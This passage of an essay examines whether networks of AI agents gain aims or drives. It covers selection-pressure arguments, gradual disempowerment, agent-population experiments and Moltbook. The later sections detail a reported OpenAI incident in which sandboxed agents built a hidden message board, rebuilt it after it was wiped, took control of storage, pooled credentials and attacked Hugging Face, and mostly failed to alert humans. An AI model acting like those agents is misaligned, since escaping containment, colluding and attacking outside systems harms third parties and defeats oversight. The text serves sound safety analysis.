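Critics commenting on the post doubted that the story works without ordinary misalignment. They asked why no firm would protect the air if each AI manager did what its shareholders wanted and the shareholders wanted to keep breathing. He replied that regularly consulting its AI manager slows a firm down, so the board stops doing it to stay competitive, while wishing that all the other boards would agree to slow down too. The manager obeys its instructions, and the failure is in the bargaining between firms.

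Another objection was that an advanced economy could keep people alive at very little cost, so firms that did so would hardly fall behind. In the delivery network example, the considerate network shrinks to 9 percent of the total if being considerate slows its growth by five percentage points, but keeps 49 percent if it slows growth by a tenth of a point. He accepted that the long-run cost is tiny, but thought that ignoring human values would bring a real advantage early on, when firms are racing to automate. Nobody has measured that advantage. It would probably vary a lot between industries, so the scenario is more believable for, say, arms or financial trading than for the economy as a whole.

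The diagnosis still matters for what people should do. Making each AI system care about human survival would help, and so would reducing competitive pressure through agreements that let every firm slow down together. A programme that only inspects AI systems one at a time would miss the second option.

### Livestock or pests

Hendrycks applies selection to the AI systems themselves. He takes three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The second condition requires only some similarity from one version to the next, not reproduction. Web browsers meet all three conditions. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Chrome's underlying technology has since spread to Internet Explorer's successor, Edge.

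Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers mate again sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Suppose one firm tells its AI sales agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also break the law undetected, so it will tend to sell more, and other firms will copy it. Agents that make themselves hard to remove, for example by becoming part of a power grid or a payment system, will also tend to stay in use. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish even if many developers build altruistic ones.

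Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but consider them too weak to support this conclusion, because farm animals also meet them. Farmers choose which bulls breed and exclude those that gore people. AI companies likewise favour obedient and helpful systems, because customers and regulators want them. Engineers also change systems deliberately, sometimes redesign them from scratch, and borrow ideas from competitors, which tangles lines of descent and weakens natural selection.

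The last point depends on the kind of borrowing. Suppose that in every cycle a tenth of each delivery network's riders move to the other network for reasons unrelated to growth. The faster-growing network's share then settles at about 55 percent. But if the slower-growing network copies the other's policy because it is winning, the policy spreads faster than it would through growth alone. Companies mostly copy winners, so borrowing may well speed up selection.

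Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks on one point, that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry examine how close that is in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment.

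In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections to the comparison with livestock. They say it assumes central control, but anyone can copy and modify an AI model released for download. Even if its makers select for docility, an online platform may later select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may select for whatever gets past the filters. They also say that breeders choose cows for traits such as milk, which don't affect who is in charge, while people choose AI systems for cognitive ability, the one advantage that keeps people in charge.

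Boudry replies that selection by many people with different tastes is still selective breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without any central programme, and variety in breeders' choices makes it less likely that all AIs will converge on one dangerous type. He also notes that chess computers have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. The point about farmers is good, but the chess computers are weaker evidence, because a program that can only choose chess moves has no means of escaping control. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it can do other things. Boudry considers it plausible that some AI will go feral eventually, and expects a long contest like that between computer viruses and antivirus software. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that attempts to eradicate feral systems would favour those best at evading them. Something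 similar may have happened in China, where the miners who stayed in business after the ban were presumably the ones who could hide.

The comparison with breeding is a better defence of the Brussels group's position than the network's lack of a utility function. In Heylighen's model, useful links grow stronger, so the users act as breeders, selecting for usefulness. This protects people only to the extent that what benefits the users benefits everyone, and exchanges can harm third parties. The defence also depends on the users being people. Once AI agents choose which other AI agents to work with, people select for docility only indirectly, through their choice of agent.

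According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network that publicised the paper, Müller and colleagues recommend that people keep absolute, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. A global brain as Heylighen describes it has no centre that could exercise that control.

### When people are no longer needed

Selection can also weaken people's position without favouring any particular kind of AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI takes over that work, people lose a source of influence, even if nobody seizes power.

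Suppose a government gets 80% of its income from taxes on wages. It has a strong interest in schools and hospitals, because sick and uneducated people earn little, and a general strike would ruin it. Later, AI does most of the work, and 90% of the government's income comes from taxes on a few AI companies. The government now loses little if schools decline or workers strike. If a neighbouring country spends less on schools and more on data centres, it grows faster, and the government faces pressure to do the same, much like the delivery network with sick pay. The AI companies can also pay for campaigns and lobbyists, who may win laws that further reduce citizens' influence.

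Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen through ordinary trends and incentives, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI, and could end in an existential catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and produced by many agents. It describes one path in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive. Because there would be no single agent to correct, preventing this would largely mean managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

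*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they generally assume AI keeps advancing while people lose their influence. That assumption needs defending, because people who lose their wages buy less, so the firms that replaced them lose customers. Until the transition is complete, people can also vote, strike or block a road to a data centre. A fast and painful transition would probably provoke enough resistance to interrupt it, but a slow and comfortable one might not. This is why the cheap goods and generous retirement packages in Critch's story matter more than they seem to. Disempowerment is therefore most plausible where each step leaves most people better off for the moment.

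### A network with no rivals

The defenders' best reply is that selection has had no chance to fit the network as a whole for survival. Organisms are good at surviving because their ancestors outlasted countless rivals, but a planetary network has no rivals, ancestors or siblings. Ronfeldt's *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?* quotes articles from 2019 and 2020 in which the evolutionary theorist John Stewart, who worked with Heylighen's research group, makes the underlying point: "There can only be one global organization at a time". Heylighen, too, thought in 2007 that several competing superorganisms were unlikely, partly because worldwide communication would make people's preferences and standards more alike.

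Defenders can add that evolution often rewards cooperation. Genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells into bodies. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI might one day become a single "evolutionary individual", much as two microbes once merged to form the complex cells from which all plants and animals descend. On this view, the parts of a global brain should end up helping one another.

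The defence is right that selection between planets can't have given a global brain anything like an animal's means of protecting itself. That makes it less likely to resist people in clever ways, though possibly also more fragile, since it has never had to survive anything. But the defence depends on there being only one network. Ronfeldt, who has studied networks and conflict for decades, answers that worldwide communication has made the world less uniform and that, with China's rise, countries disagree more about which values are universal. He expects perhaps five to ten vast AI-based entities. Schneider also allows for several global brains. These networks would compete for users, chips and electricity, and the faster-growing ones would come to dominate.

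The two halves of the defence also conflict, because competition between groups is one of the main reasons cooperation spreads within them. Suppose some firms publish the fixes they find for security flaws, and others only use those fixes. Each firm's business grows by one percent for each percent of publishers in its region, but publishing reduces a firm's own growth by ten percentage points. The table shows the volume of business before and after one year.

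| | Publishers | Other firms | Publishers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First region | 80 → 136 | 20 → 36 | 80% → 79% |
| Second region | 20 → 22 | 80 → 96 | 20% → 19% |
| Both regions added up | 100 → 158 | 100 → 132 | 50% → 54% |
| One merged region | 100 → 140 | 100 → 150 | 50% → 48% |

Publishers lose ground inside each region, but they gain overall because the region with more of them grows much faster. If the regions merge, publishers only lose ground. A single planetary network is like the merged regions. Because it has no rivals, selection can't fit it for survival, and it also lacks one of the forces that would have made its parts cooperate. Stewart recognises this and concludes that competition won't produce a cooperative global organisation, so humanity will have to build one on purpose. That means somebody will have aims for it.

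Other forces can still support cooperation, such as reputation and the prospect of future dealings, and Heylighen relies on both. But they have to restrain competition among the parts, which continues whether or not the whole has rivals. A body's cells also compete, and cancer results when one lineage escapes the body's controls. Bitcoin would use electricity even if it were the only currency, because its consumption comes from miners competing with one another. A global brain could likewise use more power and land because its members compete, even if it had no rival network.

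### Winning by letting go

Goertzel offers a different reason for optimism. He argues that an AI that can create any successor it likes has more designs to choose from than one that will only create successors that continue its own identity, so it is more likely to produce a winner. He says a system that insists on keeping its original utility function is at the same disadvantage. If powerful AIs did compete, the ones that cared about preserving themselves or their goals would therefore tend to lose.

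The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a system that chooses among more designs can expect a better successor. If the quality of each design is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 0.75 and the best of ten about 0.91. But by the same reasoning, any restriction on successors is a disadvantage, including a refusal to build one that would harm people. Hendrycks likewise compares a sales agent that won't break the law with one that only avoids getting caught. Competition that removes systems' attachment to themselves would therefore also remove their attachment to us. Goertzel describes the likely winners as systems "simply concerned with creating the most powerful successor systems".

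A better version of his point is that selection needs later systems to resemble earlier ones. If each AI replaced itself with something completely different, no trait, selfish or otherwise, could build up over time. But this would help only if successors also differed from their makers in their ability to gather resources and produce strong successors, because families of systems that passed on this ability would soon outnumber those that didn't.

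Goertzel doesn't think simple competition between powerful AIs is very likely, partly because he expects advanced technology to end scarcity. Bitcoin mining gives some reason to doubt his reasoning. Mining machines have become many thousands of times more efficient since 2009, yet miners use far more electricity than they did then because they compete for shares of a fixed reward. Abundance ends competition for things people can have enough of, such as food, but does much less to end competition for market share, military advantage or political influence, where one side's gain is another's loss.

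## What networks of AI agents have done in experiments and in the field

The agents in the Brussels simulations follow simple rules. Many nodes of today's internet are AI agents, which are far more capable. They are language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text) that can use tools and work on a task over many steps. Researchers have experimented with groups of them, and in July 2026 about 1,200 of them got together without permission. This evidence bears on whether a network without a controller can acquire aims, and whether it can get drives from its nodes.

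### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether AI agents can settle on a convention that nobody chose for them. Each population had 24 agents, all running on the same model. At every step, the program paired two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five games. Its instructions didn't mention a wider group, and it earned nothing for agreement beyond the pair.

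If the agents picked at random, a pair would match one time in ten, so each agent would expect 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points per game. Once everyone uses the same letter, each agent gets 100. Populations settled on one letter with all four models the team tried, and did so within 15 rounds with three of them. Populations of 200 agents settled about as quickly.

The choice of letter is more surprising. When the list contained only Q and M, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 had no significant preference at first, choosing M 50.8 percent of the time. By their third game they chose it about 56 percent of the time, because they reacted differently to the same experience when the letters were swapped. An agent that had tried M and met Q, then tried Q and met M, went on to choose M 85 percent of the time. An agent that had tried Q and met M, then tried M and met Q, went on to choose Q only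 45 percent of the time. M's lead grew in later games because agents kept meeting M and finding that it worked. A developer who tested one agent by itself would not have found the group's bias.

The team then took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always chose the other one. In an earlier experiment with people, a minority of about 25 percent was enough to change a convention. Among AI agents, the share needed depended on the model and the letter. It was 67 percent in one case and 2 percent, or a single agent in a population of 48, in another.

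These populations have goal-like dynamics. They settle on a letter and can keep it until many agents dissent, although no agent is trying to defend it. This is very different from a drive, because keeping a letter requires no resources and having more would not help. Ashery and colleagues caution that they paired agents at random, used letters instead of conventions that people care about, and never mixed models within a population.

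### Testing for more than a sum of parts

A group may also divide up work in a way no member could manage alone. Riedl (2025) looked for this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* with a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate, and they don't know how many others are playing.

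Agents that all reason alike do badly when their numbers must add up to a target. If all ten name the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so they cannot hit a target of 437. They could hit it if seven said 44 and three said 43, but they would have to take different roles without discussing it.

To detect such roles, Riedl measured synergy, which is information that several parts carry together and none carries alone. A hall lamp with a switch at each end is a simple example. The lamp is on when the switches are in different positions, so one switch tells us nothing about the lamp, while the two together tell us everything. If nobody touches them, the lamp's state now also predicts its state a minute from now. One of Riedl's tests compares the two kinds of prediction:

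score = what the whole predicts about its own future − the sum of what each part predicts about it

For the lamp, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. If the switches always moved together and we could work out the lamp's state from either one, the result would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. A group whose members duplicate one another can therefore get a negative score even if it has some synergy.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the first, the agents got only the rules. In the second, they also got invented personalities, each with an occupation and values. In the third, they got personalities and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl found synergy in all three conditions, but the evidence comes from pooling many groups. When the groups were tested one at a time, only about 3.5 percent passed the test described above at the usual 5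 percent level, which is no more than chance would produce.

The agents' guesses, taken three at a time, reliably predicted the group's next error only in the third condition, which Riedl reads as a shift from a collection of individuals to a coordinated group. But these groups didn't win significantly more often. Success was associated with the combination of synergy and alignment on the same signal, and neither predicted it alone. Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave similar results to GPT-4.1, while a much smaller Llama model mostly kept swinging between guessing too high and too low.

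Riedl tests only one task and doesn't claim that the group beats a single agent or that synergy implies thought. The October 2026 paper *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* nevertheless uses the study as an example of the kind of test that should back any claim that a group of AI systems is more than the sum of its parts. The rules of the game set the target, and the best-coordinated groups were those whose members an experimenter had told to think about each other. This matters for the safety argument because the experiment shows agents organising themselves around a goal they were given, rather than a network forming a goal.

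### A forum for agents

Moltbook is a discussion site, opened in January 2026, where AI agents post, comment and vote but are given no common task. People are supposed only to watch. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that the site claimed more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents and describes the site as the largest lasting society of agents open to the public.

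*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month. They responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on outsiders. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers the site's first eight months, finds many of the statistical regularities of human online communities, along with some patterns that may be unique to AI.

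Attention on Moltbook is extremely unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which a tenth of the posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes, so the average post in that tenth got about 259 times as many as the average post in the rest. This pattern looks like the result of the self-reinforcing growth that can occur in challenge propagation.

Others doubt that the agents interact much. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether they hold sustained, responsive conversations, as people do. It concludes that Moltbook is either largely a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour or a form of social life very different from ours. This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' findings, because an agent can copy the style of popular posts without conversing with anyone.

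It is also hard to tell how much of the activity comes from the agents themselves. An owner can tell an agent what to post, so a manifesto about machine freedom may be a person's joke. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from emergent behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. No agent runs Moltbook, but Meta bought it in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), so one company can now change the rules by which posts and agents gain attention.

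### The message board at OpenAI

The strongest evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills on 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them began communicating through an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

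These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5 percent on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the two models were similar in scale and both ran with reduced safeguards.

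Impossible exercises led many agents to the board. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these made up 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The longer a model could work on its exercise, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

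The board had begun much as Heylighen would predict. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared storage service, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and left their own. This is stigmergy, and it was happening long before anyone at OpenAI understood how much the agents were communicating.

The board also recovered from an attempt to remove it. On 5 July OpenAI took the storage service offline after finding that agents had gained control of it, and the next day it switched to a fresh copy, which erased all the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July. Within about 20 hours of the first runs that METR examined, agents were exchanging messages again. They can't have learned this from the erased messages. OpenAI says that the research model had been in training while an earlier board existed, and that the training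 had reinforced the use of improvised channels. So the model kept the habit, and any large group of its copies could rebuild the network without the old messages.

The network recovered less well from losing many agents at once than from the cleaning of the medium they used. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at the same moment, apparently because some outside process ended their runs. They included all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply, and the attack was winding down when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

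### Coordinators that nobody appointed

No person or program had given the agents a plan for working together, but some soon began organising the others. About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined that had the same exercise as the board's founder and a much larger budget, and the founder gave it its notes. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work from the newcomer, directly or through others. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half of all the agents. By 11 July the newcomer's share of assignments had fallen to about 5 percent as other coordinators became busier.

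Busseniers built hierarchy into her simulated networks before running them. On the board, hierarchy formed in less than a day among agents that started as equals except for their exercises and budgets. No coordinator controlled the whole board, and it kept going as the coordinators' influence rose and fell.

The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. A message could put a job on hold, veto it or name its owner. When one agent asked whether it could email a real researcher for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent dropped it. The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

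Some of the rules spread the way letters spread in Ashery's populations. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent, apparently independently, had the same idea because the list of messages had grown too long. Others copied it, and one such mailbox eventually collected 124 entries. After an agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys for this purpose. The Brussels model assumes honest agents, but this network was starting to build a defence against false ones. However, one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

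### The aim they shared

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored their exercises worked. It looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled the reasons in their chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
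| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI instead says the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions. The table partly supports both accounts, since most agents had both reasons. METR's analysis labeled about 60 percent of the agents as mainly wanting to understand the scorer and about 30 percent as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. But METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents were lying but couldn't rule it out.

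The common aim rested on a mistake. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would read their records and fail any agent that hadn't reached the answer in the intended way. OpenAI ran no such check, so each agent could have passed by submitting an answer already on the board. Instead, hundreds of them spent days on a project that none of them needed. The network had an aim in the sense that its members pursued it together, divided the work and tried new methods when old ones failed, but the aim didn't serve the members' interests.

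This is the clearest known case of many agents adopting a common aim without a central planner. But each agent started with the goal of passing its exercise, and all of them had to get past the same scorer, so it isn't surprising that they converged on it. The nodes of a global brain might include a hospital, a teenager and a trading program, which have no scorer in common.

### Copies of one model

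Nearly all the agents on the board ran on the same model, which probably made cooperation much easier. METR noticed that agents understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense by themselves, perhaps because the sender and the reader were so alike. It also saw no free riding. Heylighen considers free riders the main obstacle to a human superorganism, but these agents mostly joined in the common work and shared what they found, though they could have concentrated on their own exercises and left that work to others. The cells of a body cooperate partly because they carry the same genes, and copies of a model are similar in a comparable way.

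Similarity among agents is bad for everyone else because it makes it less likely that any agent will object. Suppose each of 1,200 agents had a one in 1,000 chance of alerting a human, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent. If the agents are so alike that they all decide the same way, the chance stays close to one in 1,000. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried.

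Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part, but more often they went along with the group. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined.

A network of people and different kinds of machines should contain more dissenters, which favours the Brussels picture, though how strongly depends on how varied the nodes are. If millions of people delegate their errands to agents that run on three or four models, a network that looks diverse may behave much more like the board at OpenAI. Neither Ashery's team nor Riedl mixed models within a group, so their experiments can't show how much variety a network needs.

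### Drives inside the nodes

The board had no utility function of its own, but the agents on it collected resources. They obtained internet access, computing power and administrator rights on OpenAI's storage service, partly because these would help with any exercise. Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample were interested in infrastructure or credentials for general use. Omohundro and Bostrom predict similar behavior for a single agent. Here, agents with different exercises pooled what they had, as one would expect of a group whose members have different goals but want the same resources.

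Some agents risked their own survival by volunteering for experiments that were likely to crash their runs. Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part, arguing that those agents' own exercises were lost anyway. One agent considering this wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another was reluctant to waste its remaining budget but appears to have agreed. A third dropped a planned experiment shortly before handing in its work, after estimating that the experiment had less than a 5 percent chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20 percent chance of spoiling its own result.

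These agents treated their own continuation as a means to an end and gave it up when it was no longer useful, which is consistent with Bostrom's account. The project continued without them because they left their notes and tools to the other agents. So a network can keep a project going even if its agents have no strong wish to keep running.

Several objections limit what we can infer about drives. One reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests a simpler explanation: the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. This may well be right, but goals adopted because they help finish a task are instrumental goals, so this explanation is not an alternative to them.

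A better objection is that the behaviour came from training, not from reasoning about means. OpenAI teaches its models to work with copies of themselves through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing their surroundings. If training is the cause, different training should produce different behaviour, and we can infer little from Omohundro's argument about how common the behaviour will be. But for a network, the origin of a node's habits matters less than whether it has them, and agents trained this way will bring the habits to any network they join.

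OpenAI also says the incident reflects unusual conditions. When it added the instructions and software that normally surround its models, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary experiments. The company was testing its own safeguards. Even if the results are accurate, they show that people can restrain nodes they control, and a global brain would also contain nodes whose owners don't restrain them.

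### Planning for many agents at once

Until recently, AI companies published little on such problems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found no paper in its collection that was mainly about the safety of several AI systems together, although DeepMind had a team working on related questions.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts possible failures by the agents' goals. Agents that share a goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude against the interests of others. The board at OpenAI was mostly a case of collusion, with spells of poor coordination when agents overwrote one another's work. The paper's seven risk factors include selection pressures, which Critch's agent-agnostic processes also depend on, and emergent agency, in which a group acquires goals or abilities that its members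 lack.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at DeepMind come even closer to the Brussels view. They argue that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent has it, and call this the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". The hypothesis is similar to Heylighen's claim that superhuman intelligence will be distributed, though more modest. But Tomašev and colleagues treat it as a reason for new safeguards, because most existing ones apply to individual systems. Schneider has much the same worry about testing one chatbot at a time.

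The July incident gives the hypothesis some support. METR thinks the agents together reached several milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability would probably have missed, partly because some of them risked their own runs to gather information for the rest. METR also notes that they never found a general way past the scorer during the period it studied, and that some of the coordination may have distracted them. A group of agents can therefore do better than its members in some respects and still be wrong about how its work is graded.

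Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents trade with one another in controlled virtual economies, either sealed off from the outside world or only partly open to it. Market rules would govern the trades, and people would add audits, reputation scores and oversight. This resembles Heylighen's offer network, except that someone deliberately sets the boundaries and monitors what happens inside them. OpenAI's test environment was also meant to have boundaries, but the agents got past them within days. The reputation scores would also have to come from outside the group. On the message board, agents earned thanks and cooperation by helping with the common project, so scores that they gave one another would probably have favoured the agents that joined the attack over the one that refused.
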